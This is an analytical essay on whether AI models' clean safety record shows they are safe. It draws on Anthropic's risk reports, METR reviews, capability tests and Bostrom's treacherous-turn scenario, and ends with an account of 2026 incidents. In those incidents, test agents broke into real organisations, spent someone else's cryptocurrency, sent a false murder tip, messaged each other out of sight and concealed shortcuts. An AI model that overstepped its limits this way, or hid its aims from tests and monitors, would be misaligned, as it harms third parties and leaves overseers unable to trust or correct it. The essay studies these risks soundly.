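The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. By the end of November 2026, ChatGPT had been available for 48 months. Suppose one person thinks AI is safe, meaning h is zero, and another thinks h is 5%. If some model was able to cause a catastrophe in all 48 months, the second person should have given a clean record only an 8.5% chance, and the record favours "safe" by about 12 to 1. But if no model was able to cause one in the first 42 months, and there was a 10% chance that some model could in each of the last six, the record favours "safe" by only 1.03 to 1.

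| Assumed chance that a model was able (c) | Chance of a clean record if h is 5% | Likelihood ratio for "safe" | Highest h the record allows (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in all 48 months | 8.5% | 12 | 6% |
| 100% in the last ten months, zero before | 60% | 1.7 | 26% |
| 10% in the last ten months, zero before | 95% | 1.05 | 100% |
| 10% in the last six months, zero before | 97% | 1.03 | 100% |

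In the last row, the record doesn't rule out any level of risk. Even if a model able to cause a catastrophe were certain to do so within the month, the chance of a clean record would still be 53%.

When the monthly risks are small, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is roughly h times the sum of the c values. That sum, the real exposure in months, is 48 in the first row and 0.6 in the last. With c fixed at 10%, the record would have to span about 41 years to favour "safe" by 12 to 1.

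The formula also overstates how strongly the clean record supports safety, because it treats the models' ability to cause a catastrophe as independent from month to month. If this month's best model cannot cause a catastrophe, the same model probably won't be able to next month either. If the 10% in the last row is instead a single chance that the models were able to cause one throughout the six months, the chance of a clean record with h at 100% rises from 53% to 90%.

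A record without disasters is equally likely whether the models were unable to cause a catastrophe or were capable of causing one but safe, so the record can't distinguish between the two, however long it is. Telling them apart requires separate evidence of what the models could do.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the models' ability over this period. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long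 it can run unattended.

The first five values in the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which takes it from The Information.

| Model | Months after ChatGPT's release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 24 | 40 minutes |
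| GPT-5 | 32 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 | about a working week |

During the first half of the record, every public model had less than a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

The recent values are rough. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of its upper limit. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

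*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, appeared on 20 November. By Faisal's account, the time horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months, although most of the human completion times in the new suite were estimates. Models did much worse on the tasks in the update that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

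Models do worse on real work than on METR's tidy tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used such company data to estimate the length of task that agents finish 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure in the models' favour. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

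Naam's figures are a good reason not to read "a working week" as "a week of anything", but they are less reassuring about deliberate harm. An 80% success rate matters to a manager who has to check the work, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If an attack works one time in 20 and failures have no consequences, 14 tries give about an even chance of at least one success. Breaking into a computer also resembles METR's tasks more than it resembles running a research team, because the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt worked.

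Nobody knows what time horizon a model would need to cause a catastrophe, or whether time horizon is the right measure. Tests of particular dangerous skills are more direct evidence of whether a model could cause one.

### Break-ins, self-replication and laboratory work

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models, built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. With a fixed amount of computation, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed fewer than two steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed about ten. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result shows that the model could take over a weakly protected system, but not that it could take over a well-guarded one.

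The same institute has tested whether models could copy themselves and survive on other computers. In April 2025 it published 20 families of tasks, which covered obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), installing a copy and keeping it running. The best of the five models passed more than half the time in 15 families. But the models had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running, and the institute concluded that they were not yet a credible threat.

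People most often fear that a model might help a beginner do something terrible in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no written protocols and chose their own materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

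Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

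This trial is better evidence about the models' ability than millions of ordinary conversations, because every participant was attempting the task. Its results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models give novices a large boost. It did not test trained biologists, who might gain from a model in other ways, or any model released since.

### Inability arguments and warning thresholds

Developers use results like these to build inability arguments, the part of a safety case meant to show that a system could not cause the harm even if it tried. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no". METR said it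 would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on this evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests pointed to inability and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field.

That second reason is also an inference from a clean record, and a sound one. Thousands of companies would have profited from automating a field of research and had good reason to announce it, so if the model could have done it, somebody probably would have by then. The absence of catastrophe is much weaker evidence that the model couldn't cause one, because hardly anyone has tried.

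A clean record and the models' inability to cause a catastrophe overlap almost completely as evidence of safety, though people sometimes present them as separate supports. The more certain it is that past models were unable to cause a catastrophe, the less anyone has learned from their record about how a capable model would behave. When a developer can no longer argue that its newest model is unable to cause one, the record of earlier models can't replace that argument.

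Anthropic may be near that point in one area. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI helps double the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and called that judgment uncertain.

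METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growing spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

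Crossing this threshold does not mean that a model can cause a catastrophe. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that METR had found AI still unable to make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. The threshold matters here because faster progress shortens the time between a model that can't cause a catastrophe and one that can.

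### The months that count

Every measurement up to the summer of 2025 suggests that the models could not have caused a catastrophe. Models could not reliably finish an hour's work until 2025, the UK institute found no credible threat of self-replication that spring, and the laboratory trial that summer found at most a modest benefit to novices. Those 33 months or so therefore provide almost no evidence of how a model that could cause a catastrophe would behave.

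The evidence on computer attacks changed in early 2026, with Opus 4.6 in February and the simulated takeover in April. The last eight to ten months of the record are therefore some evidence about whether models that can break into weakly defended systems lead to catastrophe. But breaking into a company is still far from causing mass death or an irreversible loss of control, so c was probably well below 100% even then. For the biological route, there is no published trial of the same quality from 2026, so c is uncertain.

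In the table above, ten months give a likelihood ratio of 1.7 if c was 100% and 1.05 if it was 10%. Someone who started with even odds between "safe" and an h of 5% should now be between 51% and 63% confident in "safe". If all 48 months had counted, their confidence would be 92%.

Past models may also have been more capable than the tests showed. METR chooses the software that gives each model its tools by trying the model on a small set of tasks, and then limits how much computation the model can use. Someone with better software or more computation might get better results from the same model. That would raise c for some earlier months, making a clean record slightly better evidence of safety, but it would also mean the models were more dangerous than people thought.

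### Safeguards, attackers and patience

Even in months when a model was able to cause a catastrophe, something other than the model's own safety could have prevented one. Developers filter dangerous requests, watch for misuse and limit who can use their strongest models. A record without disasters can still be evidence that the whole service, including these safeguards, is safe. But the record applies only while the safeguards stay in place, and it is poor evidence about a stolen copy of the model or one whose weights anybody can download.

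Few people are both able and willing to attempt mass murder, so the record may be clean only because nobody made a serious attempt. The value of h depends on both the chance of an attempt and the chance that safeguards fail. If each month there is a 10% chance of a serious attempt and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it, h is 5%. It is also 5% if the chance of an attempt is 50% and the safeguards fail 10% of the time. A clean record is equally likely in both cases, so it can't show whether the safeguards are already good, as in the second case, or whether improving them would help a great deal, as in the first.

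Those two explanations would weaken as the record grew longer, but one described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom would not. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined an AI system whose aims conflict with its makers' and which understands that they would correct it if it misbehaved while it was weak. It would cooperate until it was strong enough to succeed, then turn against them, a change he called the treacherous turn. In his story, early systems have accidents, smarter ones have fewer, and people conclude from a long and accurate record that smarter systems are safer.

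For such a system, h is zero in every month when misbehaviour would fail and high once it would succeed. As long as misbehaviour would fail, a clean record is exactly as probable as with a trustworthy system, whether it covers ten months or ten years. Ordinary safety tests have the same defect if the system can recognise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

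For this theory to hold, the system would need stable aims across a very large number of separate conversations, an accurate idea of when it could win, and almost no slips. Present models don't seem to meet these requirements. METR's reviewers have to check test runs for "reward hacks", in which a model games the scoring instead of doing the task, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not waiting for a better opportunity. A model that was waiting for one would be unlikely to reveal itself for the sake of a test score.

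This is real evidence that those models were not patient schemers, but much weaker evidence about their successors. It could also become misleading, because if developers train away the misbehaviour they catch, what remains will tend to be the kind they miss.

### Do small failures come first?

One reply is that danger should grow with ability. Before a model could help kill a million people, weaker models would have helped kill ten, and before a model permanently escaped human control, others would have escaped briefly. On this view, the clean record is still evidence of safety, because it contains none of these smaller disasters either.

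The reply is reasonable for harms that vary in scale. Fraud, hacking and poisoning can all be done on a small scale, and an incompetent attacker with a mediocre model will usually cause some harm short of catastrophe. METR's measurements also show that models' abilities have risen steadily.

But steady progress can still be fast. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model with half the horizon that a catastrophe requires is only 3.6 months behind one that has enough, and a model with a tenth of it is a year behind. People would have to notice the small failures, understand them and act within that time. Anthropic admitted in its stock-market filing that it had previously recognised a speed-up in its own progress only after it happened.

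Some harms also require several skills in sequence, so one weak skill can make most attempts fail. In a hypothetical five-step plan, a model that succeeds at four steps 90% of the time and the fifth 1% of the time would complete the plan about once in 150 tries. Improving only the fifth step to 90% would raise the plan's success rate to 59%, a 90-fold increase. Published tests show such weaknesses. Models that could start new computers in the cloud had trouble with identity checks, and in the laboratory trial they could explain how to grow cells but often chose the wrong DNA. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Until the weakest skill improves, the absence of small disasters may show only that the models lack that skill.

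The argument that small failures come before large ones also no longer supports the conclusion people draw from it. A break-in at a real company by agents acting against their developers' intentions is the sort of small failure to expect first. Anyone who relied on the absence of such events before July 2026 should be more worried since then. The shuttle also had small failures first, but they did little to protect its crews because NASA treated each one as normal.

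The argument fails completely against Bostrom's scenario, in which small failures are exactly what the system avoids.

### Do new models behave like old ones?

The other reply is that the successor to a well-behaved model will probably be well-behaved too, because it usually comes from the same company and is trained in much the same way on much the same data. Similarly, a new batch of a drug from the same factory probably works like the old one.

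This argument has some merit, and it is better than counting months without a disaster because it gives a reason to expect the past to continue. It is strongest for small updates and weaker when a developer changes how it trains its models, for instance by rewarding a model for finishing long tasks with tools instead of for giving good answers in a chat. OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured the failures it later found in its long-running model.

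The risk can rise sharply even if the models' behaviour stays the same. If h stays at 5%, with no change in people's motives or the models' conduct, and c rises from 10% to 100%, the chance of a catastrophe within a year rises from 6% to 46%. A tendency to get around obstacles leads to a botched script when a model can manage four minutes of work, and to an intrusion when it can manage twelve hours.

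A developer who expects the next model to resemble the last must also expect it to cheat on tests and overstep limits about as often, unless the company can show that it has fixed the cause. The reply also depends on the developer knowing how the last model behaved, including when nobody was looking. In one report, Anthropic counts experience with its earlier models among its reasons for thinking that its current ones have no severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims or methods that their developers did not intend. In the same report, the company lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

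## Track records in Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports on the risk that its own models will help cause a catastrophe. It counts the conduct of earlier models as one piece of evidence among several. Anthropic uses that evidence to assess a danger it at first called sabotage, in which a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with the organisation's work or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For instance, a model might distort the results of safety research, either because it has aims of its own or by mistake.

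| Report | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

### The pilot on Claude Opus 4

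*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. It covered the evidence up to 20 August 2025. Anthropic (2025) based its conclusion on Opus 4's abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it.

Customers had been using Opus 4 for about three months by then, but Anthropic left out most of the evidence from that use so that the argument could also apply to later models. A new model has no record of its own when a company decides whether to release it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's claim as extending to future models within a stated scope.

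The pilot's case for safety therefore hardly relied on the record. If people had used Opus 4 without trouble, leaving that out made the case look slightly weaker than it was, which is the cautious way to err.

### Experience with prior models

In February 2026, shortly after launching Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again used its models' track record as evidence of safety. The "Experience with prior models" section of its *Sabotage Risk Report* concerns coherent misaligned goals, meaning dangerous aims that a model pursues consistently across many kinds of use. Anthropic reasoned that people had used its earlier models widely, sometimes for high-stakes work, so if any of them had been pursuing such goals, "we would likely expect to have seen warning signs". It had seen none. It concluded that its training tends to produce models without such goals, and that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its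 predecessor, Opus 4.5, for the same to be true of it.

Anthropic warned that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe. It only works if an earlier model was similar in training and not dramatically less capable, and if people inside and outside the company looked hard for warning signs and could see how customers used that model. Similarly, NASA counts only a rocket's flights in a common configuration. The safety-case template from Lee and colleagues has no such conditions, and its two predecessors had simply been "used safely".

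Even if a new model is similar to an earlier one, Anthropic added, someone could corrupt its training data and change how it behaves. A model might also do nothing suspicious for months to avoid being caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for current models because it expected to see failed or partial attempts first.

Anthropic puts all this under "prior expectations", which is a fair description. It supplies a starting belief about Opus 4.6 that other evidence then has to confirm or overturn, as the old contrast agent's record did for the new one in the example from Winkler and colleagues. The other evidence included the following.

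- Anthropic had Opus 4.5 examine the exercises used in training and score each from 0 to 100 for how far it might encourage a model to seek power. None scored above 18, though the scoring failed on a small minority of them.
- Researchers had tried to train misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to the normal process did not readily produce one with consistent hidden aims.
- Tests of Opus 4.6 itself, including simulated scenarios and study of its internal workings, found no sign of such goals.
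- Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.

Anthropic wrote that none of its main claims was sufficient alone. It also thought its case was weaker against context-dependent misalignment, in which a model adopts a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations. A clean record is weaker evidence there because those situations may rarely have come up.

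Anthropic also published a company-wide report that February, covering four kinds of catastrophic risk. Only the part on sabotage has a section on experience with prior models. The parts on chemical and biological weapons rely on tests of what the models know and on the filters around them. This reliance seems right, since a lack of attacks could mean that nobody had tried.

### The chance that a model could hide

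Anthropic's argument depends on the probability, q, that a misaligned model would have been detected. A trustworthy model will almost certainly leave a clean record, and a misaligned one will do so with probability 1 − q, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "trustworthy" is about 1/(1 − q). If q is 95%, the ratio is 20. If q is 50%, it is 2. If q is zero, it is about 1, and the record provides no evidence that the model is trustworthy.

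More use raises q for a model that occasionally slips, but not for one that can hide its aims completely. If s is the chance that a misaligned model could hide its aims completely, the record's likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/s, however long the record gets. The illustrative numbers below assume that the users and the company would have caught 95% of the misaligned models that could not hide their aims completely, and that the assessor was 90% confident in the model beforehand.

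| Chance that a misaligned model could hide (s) | Likelihood ratio | Ceiling, however long the record | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 20 | 98.9% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 5 | 97.4% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 | 94.5% |

An assessor who wants to rely more on a model's track record would do better to study whether the model can hide its aims than to wait for another year of use. Clean test results don't rule out hidden aims, since a model that could hide them from customers might well hide them from testers too.

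### METR's review and a few weeks of public use

METR read two versions of Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden misaligned goals. It thought the model might have recognised some tests as tests. It also knew of misaligned behaviour, such as cheating on tasks, that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. None of this behaviour was severe, but it suggested that the assessment might have missed more.

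METR also thought that Opus 4.5's behaviour could not give strong assurance about Opus 4.6, because the changes in scale and training, which Anthropic had described to it privately, were plausibly too large. It classed this as a minor issue because Anthropic's conclusion did not depend on that evidence alone.

METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". METR (2026) made the same remark in its review of the February version. Unlike Anthropic's inference, this one uses the model's own record, so it does not require assuming that a new model resembles an old one, but the record was only about a month long.

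A month can be a lot of exposure when many people use a model at once. Suppose they ran 40 million working sessions with it. If none ended in a particular harm, and somebody would always have noticed that harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its rate of about 1 in 13 million sessions. If people would have noticed only one case in a hundred, the limit rises to about 1 in 130,000. So a few weeks without complaints are good evidence that a model doesn't often attack its users' systems or destroy their data, since the victims would complain quickly.

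Track records are also some evidence about a model's abilities. As in METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research, the lack of announcements is informative because users who got a model to do something astonishing would probably announce it. But they may need longer than a month to learn how to get the best out of it.

A few weeks of public use provide much less evidence about sabotage. By Anthropic's definition, sabotage prepares the way for a later catastrophe, so nobody would expect the catastrophe within a month even if the model had done this. Anthropic's argument covers eight routes to catastrophe, and customers would have difficulty detecting sabotage through most of them.

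- Four concern work inside Anthropic: a general holding back of effort on safety research, targeted sabotage of that research, hidden weaknesses in code, and corrupted training data for later models.
- Two concern a model escaping control, either by copying itself to outside computers or by running unauthorised inside the company.
- Two concern other organisations: sabotage of research at another AI developer and of decisions in a major government.

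A model that had copied itself and was operating in the outside world might leave public traces within weeks, but the other routes would leave few or none. METR fully agreed with Anthropic on five of the eight routes and only "mostly" agreed on the other three, in which a model generally holds back effort, corrupts training data or sabotages government decisions. All three would be slow and hard to see, so public use without incident provides the least evidence about the routes where METR had doubts.

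METR also pointed out that Anthropic never said how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without a limit set in advance, a company can accept each new anomaly, as NASA did with the burned seals.

METR's phrase "without major incidents" could also reflect only what people knew in March. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered in August that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real outside system in January. The break-in happened during a test before the launch, so METR's statement about public use was still accurate, but METR judged the model without knowing about its most relevant failure.

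### Less weight for Mythos Preview

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026, it again cited the track record of its earlier models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that the gap in ability between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases, "and thus we accord less overall weight to this continuity argument". Anthropic still thought the argument gave some evidence.

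Its wording had changed too. In February Anthropic had started from how widely people had used the earlier models. In April it started from the claim that those models could not reliably hide misaligned goals over a large volume of use, then drew a conclusion from the lack of warning signs. In the terms used above, it claimed that s is small for Opus 4.6 and the models before it. It made no such claim here about Mythos Preview, which would have to rest on separate tests.

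The argument therefore weakens in two ways as models get better at hiding things. The old models' clean record is still evidence about those models, but it is weaker evidence about a new model that differs more from them. The new model's own record, once it has one, will also be weaker evidence than theirs was.

In the rest of its case, Anthropic considered separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would get past its safeguards. The record is relevant only to the first question. On that question, Anthropic also checked the training exercises and data, and tested the model's behaviour and its ability to keep secrets. It acknowledged that the checks had not caught every flawed exercise in time, and that the experiments in deliberately training misaligned models had used much less capable ones, which limited what they showed about Mythos Preview.

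It also reported that the model was sometimes willing to do things it should not in order to finish a difficult task, and that in rare cases earlier versions had tried to conceal what they were doing. In February, Anthropic had said it would expect partial failures before any model managed to hide its aims entirely. Concealing a shortcut falls far short of concealing a long-term plan, and the company caught it, which is somewhat reassuring about detection. The concealment was still the kind of partial failure that Anthropic had said would be a warning.

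Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released but rated the risk higher than before. These judgments are consistent because the model was much more capable and people let it work with less supervision. A company that judged risk only by its models' conduct would have lowered the rating. Anthropic had also narrowed the definition of the risk since February to exclude honest mistakes, so the increase is a little more striking than it appears.

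### The change of rating in August

Anthropic's August 2026 report covered its models as of 15 July. They included Model 2, which seemed more powerful than the best Mythos model and was not planned for release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents in which its models got into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

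The incidents ended the clean record, but they did not refute the argument from prior models. That argument was about hidden aims that a model pursues everywhere, whereas a model that breaks into a system while trying to complete a test is misbehaving openly. Anthropic therefore assessed known misalignment separately, judging it unlikely to do grave harm, and still claimed that experience with its earlier models "suggests that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely" in the new ones.

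Anthropic gave three other arguments alongside this one, based on its experiments in training misaligned models, the training of the models in question, and its tests of those models. It judged such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" based on either the experiments or the training alone, but "very unlikely" based on all four arguments together.

The combined strength of four arguments depends on whether they can all fail at once. If each favoured the hypothesis that the model is trustworthy by 3 to 1, and they were independent, together they would favour it by 81 to 1. But if there were a 20% chance that a misaligned model could fool every check that relies on its behaviour, those checks together could never favour that hypothesis by more than 5 to 1. Evidence about the training process is partly exempt from this limit because it comes from examining the training exercises and data rather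 than the model's behaviour. However, in February Anthropic had used one Claude model to examine the next model's exercises and data.

Anthropic acknowledges this dependence in how it orders its claims. In its February argument, the claim that the model could not hide its goals came third. In August, the claim that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" came first, and Anthropic listed the possibility that this might be wrong among its limitations. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted models may understand how they are overseen better than researchers believe. Anthropic thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if severe hidden misalignment existed, so the low rating depends heavily on there being no such misalignment.

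The rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also rose. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) traces this to a gap that Anthropic had overlooked for eleven months in its classifiers, the filters that screen what people ask and what models answer. During that time, Anthropic could not learn anything from a lack of alarms about what passed through the gap.

When its models misbehaved in a new way, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk, whereas NASA had responded to the burned seals by expanding what it considered normal. But Anthropic's estimate rose by one step on a verbal scale, which is hard to evaluate. NASA's risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 was precise enough for Feynman to show that it was wrong.

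### Who checks the record

METR's staff reviewed the misalignment part of the August report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the review "relatively lightweight" and says the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. METR says it made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi summed up METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

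A reviewer in that position can test the reasoning but not the record. If Anthropic writes that it has seen no warning signs, someone who has only the report must trust that it looked in the right places. For its November review of the section on automated research, however, METR received a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any such removals.

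By mid-October Anthropic had also announced that it would give METR researchers employee-level access. Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on their review before that announcement and did not have such access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from the security industry. John Strand, owner of a security-testing firm, called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought it was better than nothing but doubted that six people could audit a leading AI company, since they would have to read its internal reviews, incident reports and test results while designing their own tests. He said that in large security audits, auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach.

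## AI incidents of 2026 found weeks or months late

A clean record shows only that nobody has found a failure so far. In 2026, AI developers repeatedly discovered, weeks or months late, that their models had broken into outside systems or otherwise overstepped their limits. Until each discovery, the company's safety record looked better than it should have.

### Seven cases and their dates

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | When outsiders learned of it | Delay before discovery |
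|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological-misuse filters were off for contractors | May 2025 to April 2026 | About April 2026 | Public 14 August | Up to 11 months |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Organisations from 27 July; public 30 July | Up to 3 or 4 months |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | Late July | Public 18 September | 2 to 3 months |
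| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Agency 10 September; public late September | Up to 8 weeks |
| An OpenAI model spent someone else's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | Public mid-October | 2 to 3 months |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | OpenAI's role public 21 July | About a week |
| An Anthropic model sent a website a false murder tip | July | 28 September | Police 7 October | 2 to 3 months |

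*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which Anthropic's models had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that supplied the test environments. The models attacked real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data.

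Irregular also ran tests for Google, OpenAI and Meta, and models from all three got into real systems. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular traced the breaches to the same issue and told the developers in late July. The four companies' clean records before then were not independent evidence, because one fault in a shared supplier's tests could invalidate all four.

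The Medicare dates come from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out as a timeline. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

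*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the cryptocurrency payment, which a model made in order to complete a test. The model's written reasoning questions whether it had permission, then concludes that the money was "effectively abandoned". The dates of the false murder tip come from AI Central.

### How the cases came to light

Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July because OpenAI had just announced that its own models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence was not hard to find, but the earliest incident had gone unnoticed since April because nobody had done such a review.

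OpenAI learned that its agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. In its technical report, OpenAI says that it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems.

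The one-week delay in the table leaves out earlier warnings inside OpenAI:

- On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to get internet access that it was not supposed to have.
- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop.
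- On 5 July, after a second alert, OpenAI took the compromised system offline. It resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its monitoring raised alerts, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Outside reviewers had little chance to examine this earlier period because, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

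Victims were not a reliable source of warnings either. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, began investigating only after OpenAI emailed it. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that models have not entered other people's systems, because the owners may not know.

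NASA opened the shuttle's recovered boosters after nearly every flight, whether or not anyone suspected trouble, so finding no damage was evidence about that flight. The AI companies had transcripts of their test runs but had not examined them closely enough to notice the break-ins.

Anthropic eventually reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six had reached real organisations, about 1 in 23,500. The review did not cover everything. Anthropic later found the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, about seven months after it happened, and then the false murder tip. A search that finds nothing is evidence only about the kinds of activity it covered.

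### The contractor traffic

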